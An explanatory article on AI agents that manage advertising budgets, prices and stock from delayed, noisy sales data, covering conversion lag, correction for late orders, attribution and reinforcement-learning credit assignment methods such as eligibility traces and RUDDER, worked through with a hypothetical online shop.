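# Autonomous agents acting on delayed and noisy feedback

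## How a daily loop of acting, measuring and correcting works

Many jobs in business consist of setting a number, such as an advertising budget, a price or a stock order, then reading the sales figures some time later and adjusting it. Companies now hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs that read data, choose an action and carry it out. In many newer agents, a language model receives the figures as text and writes back a decision.

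The agent works in a loop. It takes an action, such as raising the budget of an ad campaign. Some of the people who see the ads click and buy. A tracking system records the purchases and computes a metric, such as the advertising cost per order. The agent compares the metric with a target and acts again. This is difficult because results arrive days or weeks late, and chance and other factors also affect the metric. The agent usually acts again before the full results of its last action are in.

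### Where agents run such loops

This has gone furthest in advertising. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Once an hour, a language model resets each campaign's limits on how high and how low automatic bids may go, how fast to spend and how strongly to react. Simpler programs then place bids within those limits. The system took over all the ads on a large platform in December 2025. *LangBP* (2026) reports a seven-day live test on an e-commerce ad platform, in which a small language model refreshed every campaign's strategy hourly. *AdCoEvo* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate language-model roles for budget planning, adjustment of each ad's target cost and end-of-period diagnosis.

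The big platforms' products leave more decisions to people. Amazon Ads (2025), in *Boost advertising efficiency with Ads Agent*, announced an agent that can adjust the pace of spending across hundreds of campaigns, but users approve changes before they take effect. Moser (2026), in *Evolve your marketing with new AI tools*, presents Ask Advisor, an agent inside Google Ads and Google Analytics, as help for a marketer who stays in charge. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, use a simulated market for pricing and restocking a whole shop, partly because nobody can undo a loss in a live business.

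### The running example

An agent that manages advertising for an online shop buys 1,000 clicks a day at $1 each. Of these clicks, 2% eventually lead to an order, so a day's clicks bring 20 orders on average, at a true cost of $50 each. The ad platform records half of these orders within a day of the click, 80% within seven days and all of them within 30.

A cohort is all the clicks from one day, tracked until their outcomes are known. In this shop, a cohort has produced about 10 orders after a day, 16 after a week and 20 after a month. The platform records about 20 orders on an ordinary day, but only about half of them come from that day's clicks. The rest come from older cohorts.

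The final count also varies by chance. When many people each have a small, independent chance of buying, the standard deviation of the count (its typical distance from the average) is roughly the square root of the average, which here is about 4.5 orders. Around two in three cohorts get 16 to 24 orders, so their cost per order ranges from about $42 to $63 even when the ads, shop and customers stay the same. This variation, which the agent's actions did not cause, is noise.

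The numbers are invented, but real ones are similar. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports purchase rates of 1.75% and 1.30% per website visit for two firms. All conversions (purchases or other desired acts) at these firms came within a day of the start of the visit. Conversions took longer in public data from the ad company Criteo, which the paper cuts off at 12 days. There, 45.6% came within a day of the person first seeing the ad, 23.1% between one and four days, and 18.7% between four and eight. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao and Yang, 2022) puts the first-day share in a Criteo dataset at over 58.7%.

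### Policy, reward and gain

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it knows. Hu and colleagues write the choice as u ~ π(· | h), where u is the action, π is the policy and h is everything the system can observe at that moment: the state of the campaign, its own past actions and the results that have settled. The results missing from h matter in a slow loop, where on any given morning h lacks half the orders from yesterday's clicks.

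A simple policy for the shop might be to cut the budget by a tenth when the cost per order is above $55, raise it by a tenth when the cost is below $45, and otherwise leave it unchanged. A language model's policy is rarely that explicit, and is whatever the model does in response to its instructions and the figures it gets.

The reward is a number that scores how well things went after an action. For the shop, it could be the profit on the orders minus the money spent on clicks. The reward can also include other aims. In one layer of the system that Wu and colleagues built, a learning program picks a bidding method every two minutes. Its reward is the value gained minus the cost, with small penalties for switching methods and for straying from the planned rate of spending.

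In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy toward the actions that earned more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a modest version at Meta, where a formula with a couple dozen adjustable numbers already turns the state of a campaign into a bid, and reinforcement learning only tunes those numbers. Under-trained policies stay off live traffic, because a slightly wrong one can lose millions of dollars within hours. A language-model agent doesn't have to learn this way, because its behavior can change when it reads new figures and notes, even if its internal numbers stay fixed for months.

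Gain is the fraction of an observed gap that the agent tries to correct in one step. If the shop's agent reads a cost of $60 per order against a target of $50, a gain of 1 means it tries to remove the whole $10 today, while a gain of 0.3 means it tries to remove $3 and checks again tomorrow. Engineers set such numbers explicitly in conventional controllers. For example, one of the bidding programs in HOBA weights the current error by 0.5, the accumulated past error by 0.1 and the error's rate of change by 0.05. A language model also has a gain, which nobody sets explicitly but which shows in how sharply the model cuts a budget after a bad reading.

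### Slow effects, slow records and late reading

The feedback lag is the time between an action and when someone can read its outcome. It has different causes, and a remedy for one does nothing for another.

The effect itself may be slow, as when someone clicks an ad on Monday and buys after payday. An ad's effect can also build up over repeated views, and *Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (2025) models both this buildup and the delay. Better software can't shorten this part of the lag, since the order does not exist yet. Researchers face the same wait. In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of predicting conversions on live traffic for eight days, but computed the results only after every cohort's 30-day conversion window had ended.

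Feedback can also arrive late because a purchase is recorded slowly. A shop might take orders by phone and upload them to the ad platform once a week. The time between the purchase and its appearance in the data is the reporting delay. On a dashboard, this delay is hard to tell from a slow effect, where the customer takes time to buy. *Display campaign performance fluctuations*, a Google help page for advertisers, uses the term "conversion lag" for both. According to the page, conversions can appear up to 90 days after the click, while the spending appears in full, so a recent cost per conversion may look too high.

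Finally, the order may already be in the data before the agent checks. The operator controls this delay, and Wu and colleagues measured its effect in their system. Updating the limits every four hours instead of every hour made performance 3.8% worse because the limits became outdated. Updating every 30 minutes improved performance by 1.2%, but doubled the cost of the model calls and made the decisions more volatile. The shop has less to gain from hourly checks, because a daily check adds at most one day to a lag that can reach 30.

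### Why lag and noise are worse together

If the shop had lag but no noise, every cohort would bring exactly 20 orders, exactly 10 of them within a day. The agent would learn the precise result of each action, and if it knew that half the orders arrive within a day, it could double the first day's count instead of waiting. With noise but no lag, the agent would see each cohort's full count the same evening. It would learn little from one count, but it could average over several days. The standard deviation of an average over n days is 4.5/√n, or about one order a day after 20 days.

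Averaging over more days reduces noise but makes the information older, and with lag it is already old before the averaging starts. Waiting less doesn't solve this, because many orders are then still missing. Li and colleagues describe this dilemma for prediction models, writing that "fresh supervision is incomplete, while complete supervision is stale."

In the running example, suppose the share of clicks that lead to an order falls by a tenth. A cohort now brings 18 orders on average, and the true cost rises to about $56. Assume, as a rough rule, that the agent accepts the fall as real once it is twice the standard deviation of the average. Assume too that the agent counts every cohort's orders at the same age and knows what share to expect by then.

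| Age at which the agent counts a cohort | Average orders counted before the fall | Standard deviation of one count | Cohorts needed | Days from the fall until the agent has them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 3.2 | 40 | 41 |
| 7 days | 16 | 4.0 | 25 | 32 |
| 30 days | 20 | 4.5 | 20 | 50 |

Without any lag, the agent would have good reason to react after 20 days. Counting very early works badly because a day-old cohort has only half its orders, and smaller counts are proportionally noisier. Waiting for complete cohorts is slowest. Counting at a week works best of the three, but the agent still spends $32,000 at the worse rate before it has good reason to react.

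This is probably too favorable to the agent, since it assumes that the timing of orders stays the same. Li and colleagues point out that counts from a short window can't show whether fewer customers will eventually buy or whether they are just buying later. If customers start taking longer to decide, the one-day and seven-day counts fall just as they would if sales had dropped.

Daily results are noisier for smaller accounts. At an average of three orders a day, the standard deviation is about 1.7, more than half the average. Wu and colleagues found that their system did worse than usual on campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, which were 2.8% of the total. The system falls back on a more conservative controller for those campaigns.

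### What is particular to a language-model agent

Using a language model makes each decision cheaper, but it doesn't make customers buy sooner. Wu and colleagues put the cost of their model calls at $0.08 per campaign per day, compared with $20 for each manual adjustment, which a campaign used to get about twice a week. When a person has to make every change, the expense keeps changes rare, which incidentally leaves some time for results to come in. Once a decision costs less than a cent, expense no longer limits how often changes are made.

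In the shop, an agent that acts once a day takes about 30 more turns, and spends about $30,000 more, before its first cohort is complete. An agent that acts hourly takes about 720 more turns. Most of these actions will be in flight, meaning that their effect has not yet shown in the data. The agent can restore yesterday's budget at any time, but this recovers none of the money already spent.

The other difference is that a language model remembers nothing from one run to the next unless its operator puts it into the context, the text the model reads before it answers. For long jobs, operators may clear that text on purpose. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has models run a simulated company for 500 days. In early runs, two open-source agent programs did not reliably manage such a long history. The benchmark's own setup clears the record of past actions at the start of each simulated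 week, but the model keeps its standing instructions and one file of notes, which it edits itself.

Saved experience seems to help, if there isn't too much of it. The model in HOBA receives the three most similar past cases before it decides. Without them, the system's benchmark score fell by 3.6%. In a separate comparison, ten cases did worse than three because the extra ones were less relevant. The timing of these records is more worrying, because the system scores each decision and records the lesson one hour after acting, too early to count a conversion that arrives two days later. In the shop, where half the orders take longer than a day to show up, a score taken after an hour would reflect fewer than half of the orders, and the lesson drawn from it would still be added to the saved cases.

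An agent that starts each morning with a fresh context depends on what earlier runs wrote down. Suppose an agent raises its bid on the 3rd of the month. The last orders from that day's clicks arrive around the start of the next month. The run that reads them can connect them to the raise only if the notes give the date, the old and new bids, and the day on which to judge the change. If the notes contain only "cost per order too high," the next run may well cut a budget that the previous run had already cut.

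## How late-arriving results distort the most recent numbers

The shop's agent should expect yesterday's cost per order to look too high every morning, even when nothing is wrong. The platform has recorded all of yesterday's spending but only half of the orders that yesterday's clicks will bring, so each order seems to cost twice what it really does.

Suppose a cohort has n clicks, and a share p of them will eventually lead to an order. Let F(d) be the share of those orders that the platform has recorded d days after the click. The expected number of recorded orders is n·p·F(d), and the apparent cost per order is the true cost divided by F(d).

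| Age of the cohort | Share of orders recorded, F(d) | Expected orders on record | Apparent cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 10 | $100 |
| 7 days | 80% | 16 | $62.50 |
| 30 days | 100% | 20 | $50 |

Every day, a chart of the cost by click date rises toward the present, as if the ads had been getting worse for a month and had become much worse yesterday.

Sales value also lags. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied clicks that led to purchases on the Chinese shopping app Taobao. About 40% of the sales value generated within seven days of a click came in immediately, and a little over 60% came in within a day. More than half of these clicks led to more than one purchase, so a click's value can keep rising after the first order is recorded. The sample favors very active users, so the percentages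 may differ for Taobao as a whole.

### How an agent cuts a healthy budget

Suppose the agent cuts the budget by 20% every morning that the newest cohort's cost per order is above $60. On the first morning the recorded cost is $100, so the agent cuts the budget from $1,000 to $800. The $800 buys 800 clicks, which bring 8 recorded orders within a day, so the recorded cost is $100 again. Cutting the budget reduces clicks and recorded orders in the same proportion, so the recorded cost per order stays at $100 and the agent keeps cutting.

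After seven cuts, the daily budget is $1,000 × 0.8⁷, or about $210. Over those seven days, the agent has spent about $3,160 instead of $7,000 and given up about 77 orders at a true cost of $50 each, well within its limit. A lucky day could interrupt the cuts, but the first cohort would need 17 orders within a day to bring the reading below $60. The average is 10 orders, so this happens about 3% of the time.

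Some dashboards count an order on the day the customer places it, regardless of when the click happened. This gives the right cost per order when the budget is steady, because the shop spends $1,000 a day and receives 20 orders a day, or $50 each, but it gives the wrong cost when the budget changes. If the agent halves the budget, the 500 new clicks bring 5 orders that day while earlier clicks still bring 10, so the cost per order seems to fall to $33. If it doubles the budget, the dashboard shows 30 orders for $2,000, or $67 each. An agent that trusts these figures will conclude that cutting the budget makes the ads more efficient and raising it makes them less so, although they perform the same at every budget.

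### Correcting for orders still to come

If the agent knows F, it can estimate the true purchase rate by dividing the number of recorded orders by the sum of n·F(d) over the cohorts. This sum weights each click by the probability that a resulting order would have been recorded by now.

Suppose the recorded share rises by five percentage points a day, from 50% on day one to 80% on day seven. The last seven cohorts then have 91 recorded orders for $7,000, or $77 per order, so a seven-day average would also have set off the cuts. The corrected sum is 4,550 clicks instead of 7,000. Dividing 91 by 4,550 gives a rate of 2%, and therefore the true cost of $50 per order. The operator may not have to work out F by hand, since Google offers advertisers a lag report for predicting how the cost per conversion will change as late conversions come in.

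The correction enlarges chance variation along with the count. If a cohort happens to have 7 orders after a day instead of 10, the agent doubles the count to 14 and calculates a figure of $71.

Real bidding systems have had the same problem. *Adapting CMDP for OCPC Bidding with Delayed Conversions* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a platform where advertisers pay per click but set a target cost per conversion. If the charges exceed the target by more than 20%, the platform compensates the advertiser. Conventional controllers on such platforms receive data on charges immediately but on conversions later, so they overestimate the cost per conversion and bid too low. When a batch of late conversions arrives, the estimate drops and the bids jump.

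Their system adds the probability of a later conversion for every click that has not yet led to one. Across 100 ads, this cut the average error in the estimated cost to about a seventh of its previous level. For one ad they examined closely, the variance of the bids fell by more than half. In a seven-day live test against a bidder trained by reinforcement learning, the platform's revenue rose by 10% and conversions by 6%. Advertisers therefore paid about 4% more per conversion, though never enough to trigger compensation.

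Acting on predicted orders is also risky, because they may not come. In a replay of past data from 100 advertisers, Zhang and colleagues tried a version that enforced the cost limit only at the end of the campaign. It earned more, but eight ads exceeded the limit, while none did when the system enforced it at every step.

### Where the correction fails

An agent can't estimate a young cohort's F from that cohort alone, because a cohort with few buyers looks the same at first as one with slow buyers, as Li and colleagues noted in their work on the prediction system TWICE. Suppose 1,000 clicks have produced ten orders after a day. That result fits three final order rates equally well: 1% if all the orders have arrived, 2% if half have, and 4% if a quarter have. The true cost per order would be $100, $50 or $25, and the agent should respectively cut the budget, leave it alone or raise it.

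The agent can estimate F from older cohorts, but this assumes that new customers take as long to buy as earlier ones did. Suppose the shop starts selling sofas, and only a quarter of sofa orders arrive within a day. A cohort that will eventually place 20 orders has placed only 5 after one day. The agent divides 5 by the old F of 0.5 and predicts 10 orders. It therefore estimates a cost of $100 per order instead of the true $50, and again cuts a healthy budget.

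Delays do vary this much between businesses. The two firms that Tejera Vicente and colleagues studied had all their conversions within a day, while Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* gives car dealers and travel companies as examples of businesses whose customers take longer. Delays also vary between audiences. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the Taobao users most likely to buy after a click also bought soonest. A campaign that reaches less eager people may therefore both lower p and slow F.

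Li and colleagues show that updating F from the ages of the clicks behind today's orders gives a biased estimate whenever traffic changes. In the shop, half of a day's orders normally come from the newest clicks. On the day after the agent doubles the budget, 20 of 30 do, so the agent's own budget change raises its estimate of F(1) from one-half to two-thirds. Dividing the 20 orders by two-thirds gives 30 instead of the 40 that will come, so the agent calculates a cost of $67 per order and may undo a good decision. TWICE avoids this bias by weighing each arrival against the number of conversions expected from each earlier cohort.

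### Treating an unconverted click as undecided

An ad platform has to predict the value of each click, so an average over a cohort isn't enough. The naive method is to train a model on recent clicks and label every click that hasn't yet converted as a failure. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) tests this method on a public Criteo log of about 16 million clicks, with delays of up to 30 days. It reports that with short waits before labeling, the naive model scored about two percentage points lower on AUC than a model that knew the final outcomes. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. The difference disappeared when the wait was 30 days.

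A two-point difference in ranking quality can understate the damage from lag, because lag harms ranking least. If every click seems half as likely to lead to an order as it really is, the ranking stays the same but the apparent cost per order doubles.

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) introduced the approach that much later work builds on. Its model combines the probability p that a click ever converts with a distribution of waiting times for the clicks that do. Both depend on what the platform knows about the user and the ad. A click without a conversion is a censored outcome, meaning one that is missing from the data because it hasn't happened yet or nobody could record it. The idea of censoring comes from medical statistics, where a patient who is alive when a study ends has an unknown survival time.

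The waiting times between click and conversion follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, and p is the probability that a click ever converts. A click that converted after d days contributes p·λ·e^(−λd) to the likelihood, which training maximizes. A click that has gone e days without converting contributes (1 − p) + p·e^(−λe), where 1 − p covers people who will never buy and p·e^(−λe) covers people who will buy but haven't yet. A click from a few minutes ago therefore has almost no effect on the model's estimates, while one that has gone unconverted for far longer than usual counts nearly as a failure.

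By the same reasoning, the chance that an unconverted click will still convert is p(1 − F) / (1 − pF) for any distribution of delays. In the shop, this is about 1% after a day, so the 990 clicks without an order should lead to about 10 more orders, which is the number missing.

The exponential delay curve is a weak point of the model. If half of the shop's orders arrive within a day, the curve implies that over 99% arrive within a week, but only 80% do. Later models allow other shapes. *Display advertising* (2017) lists further assumptions in the 2014 model, including that the true conversion probability stays fixed over time and that a converted click never becomes unconverted. An agent that changes prices can violate the first assumption, and refunds violate the second.

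### Learning from two windows

TWICE estimates the two unknowns separately, using two time windows. By default, the system checks one hour after a click whether the person has converted, and updates its estimate of p by comparing the result with p·F(1 hour). A missing conversion therefore doesn't automatically lower that estimate. Conversions that arrive any time within 30 days of the click update only the estimate of F.

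Li and colleagues tested TWICE on 15.6 million clicks from Criteo and 174 million from an industrial advertising dataset, where 0.64% of clicks converted within 30 days. They compared each method with a naive model and with one that had the final outcomes in advance. On the Criteo data, TWICE closed 82% of the AUC gap between these two, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 18% for Chapelle's model. On the industrial data, the figures were 73%, 56% and 9%. TWICE's advantage over the best earlier method was largest for conversions that took more than two weeks.

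The live test of TWICE covered 10% of traffic on Kuaishou's Kwai ad system. Conversions were 2.1% higher and revenue 1.9% higher than with the existing system, which already corrected for delay. The existing system had predicted about 4% too few conversions, and TWICE reduced the shortfall to 1%. The company then moved all its traffic to TWICE.

Another method, from *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026), updates the prediction model directly. It estimates how each late conversion would have changed the model's parameters and adjusts them without full retraining. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it closed 56% of the gap on the Criteo data.

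All these systems learn from millions of clicks. A shop with 20 orders a day can't fit such a model, and its data probably won't support much more than dividing by F.

### When refunds arrive after sales

Refunds have the opposite effect. Suppose customers return a quarter of the shop's orders, always more than a week after the click. A cohort then ends with 15 orders that customers keep, at a true cost of about $67 each. The cost looks too high after a day, at $100 with 10 orders on record, and too low after a week, at $62.50 with 16 orders and no refunds yet. If the agent corrects for late orders but ignores refunds, it estimates a cost of $50 from the first day and may raise a budget that it should cut.

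Luo and colleagues model two delays in a row, from click to purchase and from purchase to refund. Their model estimates the chance of a purchase and the chance of a refund separately, correcting each for its own delay. It then multiplies the first by one minus the second to get the chance of a kept purchase. In a preliminary test, the predictions of a simple model that estimated kept purchases directly were 24% too high, while those of the two-step version were 4% too high. A likely reason is that the direct model couldn't distinguish people who never bought from those who bought and returned the item.

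The data covered 41 million clicks on Taobao over 25 days, with 3.7 million purchases and 2 million refunds. Refunds are so common because the sample deliberately includes extra users who often ask for them. The full method closed 81% of the AUC gap between a model that is never updated and one given the outcomes, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. These tests used logged data, not live traffic. The main comparison counted refunds only within three days of purchase, and no test counted them beyond seven days, although refunds can come weeks later.

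### How long to wait before judging a change

An advertiser can account for late conversions without a model by waiting for them to arrive. Google defines a conversion cycle as the time from a click to its conversion, plus any delay before the conversion reaches the advertiser's account. Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding* recommends waiting one to two full cycles after changing a target before comparing results with the new target. If customers usually take seven days to convert, the advertiser should also leave the latest week out of any evaluation.

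For the shop, this would mean waiting one to two weeks. One week is slightly too short for an agent with a $60 limit, because the reading for a week-old cohort is still $62.50 and doesn't fall to $60 until about 83% of the orders are in. The agent could wait longer or apply the correction after a week, which is safer than applying it after a day because fewer orders are missing.

Google advises advertisers on when to judge results, but says they can change targets as often and by as much as they like because its automatic bidding adjusts immediately. That suits a business whose needs have changed. But an agent that sets a new target every day in response to results never has a full conversion cycle under one target to evaluate. Google's bidding gives recent data less weight when conversion cycles are long, to prevent unnecessary bid cuts. An outside agent that sets budgets from raw dashboard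 figures lacks this protection unless its operator builds it in.

Waiting for complete results can make a prediction model perform worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared a model that learned from partial sales values as they came in with one that waited seven days for complete values. The first did better, with an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055, even without a correction. The complete data were out of date because shoppers' behavior changes by the hour. The case for waiting is stronger when the agent is judging a budget change, because it can leave the new budget in place until the results are in.

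### Demand that empty shelves hide

Waiting helps only if the missing result will eventually arrive. When a product sells out, customers who would have bought it place no order, so the sales records reflect the shop's stock rather than demand.

An agent that sets stock levels from past sales can therefore cause a decline like the one in the ad budget. Suppose 20 customers a day want an item on average, and the shop stocks 20 each morning. It turns people away on busy days and has units left over on quiet days, so it sells only about 18 a day on average. If the agent then stocks 18, average sales fall to about 17, and if it then stocks 17, they fall to about 16, even though demand hasn't changed. The agent may also cut the item's advertising, because clicks on a sold-out product cost money and bring no orders.

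The agent can treat sold-out days much like unconverted clicks. If the shop sold all 18 units, the agent should record demand as "at least 18." When it fits a demand curve, it should use the probability of 18 or more customers for that day, and the probability of the exact number sold for any day with stock left over. The time of the last sale also helps the agent estimate demand. If the shop usually makes three-quarters of its sales by 3 p.m. and had sold all 18 units by then, demand was probably nearer 24.

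This works poorly if the item sells out every day, since the records then contain little evidence of how high demand can go. The agent has to overstock on some days to find out.

### Orders credited to the wrong ad

Some orders reach the data on time but count toward the wrong ad, or toward none. A platform credits an ad only with orders that come within a set time of the click, called the attribution window. If the shop's operator shortens this window from 30 days to 7, a cohort will never show more than 16 orders, and its cost per order will stay at $62.50 however long the agent waits. Two campaigns with different windows can therefore show different costs per order even when their customers behave identically.

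A customer may also have clicked on several ads. The usual rule, according to *Beyond Last-Click* (2025), gives all the credit to the platform the customer dealt with most recently. If someone finds the shop through an ad on Monday, clicks an ad on another platform on Friday and then buys, the second platform gets credit for the whole order. The longer customers take to decide, the more time they have to click another ad, which then gets the credit. An agent that moves money toward the lowest cost per order may therefore underfund the ads that bring in new customers. The rule also gives platforms a reason to misreport their clicks, and the paper looks for a rule that would remove this incentive.

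Sharing the credit among several ads doesn't show whether the customer would have bought without any of them. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) notes that even elaborate attribution methods only record which ads people saw before they bought. To measure what an ad caused, the shop has to withhold it from a random group and compare sales. If 8 of every 20 credited orders would have come anyway, the ads bring in 12, at a cost of $83 each.

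Such experiments are too expensive, slow and noisy to replace daily attribution, so the paper uses them to calibrate it. In the shop, the agent would multiply each day's credited orders by 0.6, the share that the experiment found the ads had caused. That figure goes out of date as the shop's ads and customers change.

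## How an agent learns which past action earned a reward

The shop's agent can estimate what each cohort is worth by correcting for missing orders, but it still has to work out which of its actions made one cohort better than another. This problem is called credit assignment, and it is hard when the agent has changed a bid, a price or an ad almost every day for a month.

Researchers use the word "delay" for three different problems. A reward may come long after the action that earned it, as when the agent sends out a voucher that customers can't use until next month. The agent may see an old state of the world, such as last week's stock count. Or the platform may be late to report the reward for a known action, as when an order arrives 12 days after the click but with the click's date and ad attached. The three problems also call for different methods, and Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement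 Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, warn against confusing delayed observations of the state with delayed rewards in a state the agent can see.

### Why credit travels slowly

Reinforcement learning judges an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward on the day of the action, R₂ is the reward a day later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

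Suppose that on day 1 the agent can send past customers a voucher that is valid only on day 30 and brings 20 extra orders. With γ = 0.99, those orders are worth about 15 orders on day 1. With γ = 0.9, they are worth less than one, so the agent would have little reason to send the voucher. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticizes discounting because it gives nearby events a lot of credit even if they contributed little, and may make the signal from a distant but important decision too weak to recover. Thirty days is a short time for a business, so the rest of the example uses no discounting (γ = 1).

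In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate V of the future reward from each situation. Every day it compares today's estimate with what it knows a day later. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = R + γV(tomorrow) − V(today)

The agent then adds a fraction α of this error to V(today). It can learn before the month ends because it uses tomorrow's estimate in place of the rewards that come later.

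Suppose α = 0.1, all estimates start at zero and only the 20 extra orders count for now. The agent repeats the same 30 days many times, sending the voucher on day 1 of each run. In the first run, no estimate changes until day 30, when the 20 orders arrive and the agent raises its estimate for that day from 0 to 2. In the second run, day 29 leads to a day now valued at 2, so the agent raises its estimate for day 29 to 0.2. In the third run, the estimate for day 28 rises to 0.02. The estimate for day 1 first rises in the 30th run, by an amount far too small to matter. It needs about 300 runs, or 25 years, to reach half its true value.

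The same example takes trillions of runs if the agent uses α = 1/n in the nth run, which makes each estimate a plain average of everything the agent has seen. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

Credit also can't pass through a day on which the agent has forgotten the voucher. If its description of day 15 is the same with or without an outstanding voucher, both cases share one estimate, which mixes what the agent learns about the later days in each case. The agent's notes therefore need to list any unused vouchers.

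### Why whole-month totals are noisy

The agent could instead wait until day 30 and credit the voucher with everything that has happened since. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo method. Credit reaches day 1 in a single run, and without noise the estimate would pass half the true value after seven runs.

But the month's total also contains about 600 ordinary orders, which have a standard deviation of √600, or about 24.5, more than the 20 orders the voucher brings. The agent needs 12 months with the voucher and 12 without for the difference between the two averages to reach twice its standard deviation. If it knew that the voucher affects only day 30, it would compare about 40 orders with about 20 on that day and probably see the effect the first time.

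This calculation is also optimistic, because it includes random variation in the monthly total but leaves out the effect of the agent's other actions that month. If the agent always raises the budget on the day it sends a voucher, no amount of data will separate the two effects.

### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace is a compromise between these methods. For each recent situation, the agent keeps a number that determines how much a new prediction error changes that situation's estimated value. The number goes up when the situation occurs and is then multiplied by γλ each day, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When the 20 orders arrive on day 30, the agent updates its estimates for all the earlier days at once, in proportion to their traces.

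| Method | Share of day 30's surprise that reaches day 1 | Estimate for day 1 after the first run |
|---|---|---|
| One-step update | 0% | 0 orders |
| Trace with λ = 0.9 | 4.7% | 0.09 orders |
| Trace with λ = 0.99 | 75% | 1.5 orders |
| Whole-month total | 100% | 2 orders |

A higher λ carries credit back faster but adds more of the month's noise to the agent's estimates. With any λ, days shortly before the reward get the most credit, so the agent would credit a bid change on day 29 more than the voucher. The agent needs many runs with different bid changes to correct this.

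Traces fell out of use when reinforcement learning moved to neural networks, because many researchers believed the two didn't work together. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found one reason the combination can go wrong. Modern training methods give each number in the network its own learning rate, which changes during training. For a trace to be equivalent to the version that waits for later rewards, it must include the learning rate from the time of the original action, but the usual implementation applies the current rate to the whole trace.

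The corrected method did better than the usual implementation across four algorithms. In most simulated robot environments, it matched or beat PPO, a standard method that stores past experience and waits for later rewards. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses traces without storing past experience, reports results often comparable to those of methods that store it. So traces are practical again, at least where an agent can practice in a simulator, but they still can't credit an action for a reward that hasn't arrived.

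### Moving the reward back to its cause

RUDDER instead changes when the reward appears. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and can store information from earlier steps. They train it to predict the total return of a run, and the agent's new reward at each step is the change in that prediction.

In the shop, a well-trained network would predict 620 orders for the month once the agent has sent the voucher, and 600 if it hasn't, so the difference of 20 orders appears on day 1. When the extra orders arrive on day 30, the prediction already includes them and doesn't change. A lucky day 12 raises the prediction that same day, so the luck no longer adds noise to the estimate of the voucher's value. The changes in the prediction add up to the original total, with a correction at the end for the network's errors, so the same policies remain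 best. If the predictions are perfect, the agent only has to average the immediate rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested this on three small artificial tasks, where RUDDER learned faster than temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods, and its advantage over temporal-difference learning with traces grew exponentially with the delay. On 52 Atari video games, RUDDER learned faster than the PPO baseline on 32 and more slowly on 20, and had the higher final score on 29. It helped most on games with long delays, such as Bowling. They also warn that the network takes extra time to train, works poorly on very long sequences and may create false rewards. The main obstacle for the shop is that the network learns only from completed runs, and the shop completes 12 a year.

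Later methods simplified the prediction step. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes some that spread the total reward evenly over all the steps, and one that learns from random short pieces of a run instead of the whole run.

In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) compared RUDDER with a method that looks for causes directly. The method checks whether each part of the state changes more often after one action than after another, and gives credit only to decisions that pass this test. In the task, adapted from an example in the RUDDER paper, an agent decides whether to repair a watch and learns 50 steps later whether the decision paid off. Over 20 repetitions, the causal method needed an average of 1,532 runs to learn the task, while RUDDER needed 3,327. At one run a month, 1,532 runs would take more than 125 years. The causal method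 also identified the true causes every time, but the task was small and the agent could see everything in it.

### Credit in the training of language models

The same problem arises when companies train language models by reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a popular training method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and every word of an attempt gets the same credit, based on the attempt's final score. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) point out that this is a Monte Carlo method with the same high variance. They adapt RUDDER to reasoning in text. After each segment of the reasoning, they measure how likely the model is to produce the reference answer and a reference solution, and they credit the segment with the change in that likelihood. This needs no separate network, but it needs a known right answer, which a shop's pricing decision doesn't have.

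The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in this kind of training and argues that it gets harder when a model acts over many turns. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) cites evidence that methods like GRPO assign credit to individual steps inaccurately when rewards are rare. One response is to mix credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, in proportions set by how uncertain the model was at that step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this approach had the highest average success of the methods it compared on simulated household tasks and a simulated shopping site.

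Selvakumar also tried a version of the causal method on a language model that operates simulated phone and web apps. The method gave extra credit to steps that changed something, such as sending a payment, and the success rate rose from 35% to 46%. Each method had only one training run, so chance may explain some or all of the difference.

All these methods adjust the model during training, when it can attempt a task thousands of times. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* notes that in real systems, outcomes arrive slowly and nobody can freely replay what happened. A language model already managing the shop usually has to assign credit by reading its records and reasoning about them, and none of these results measure how well it does that.

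### When the agent sees an old state

Suppose the shop's stock count is always a week old. On Monday the agent reads that there were 140 units the previous Monday. It has ordered more stock every day since, so the warehouse could now be full or almost empty.

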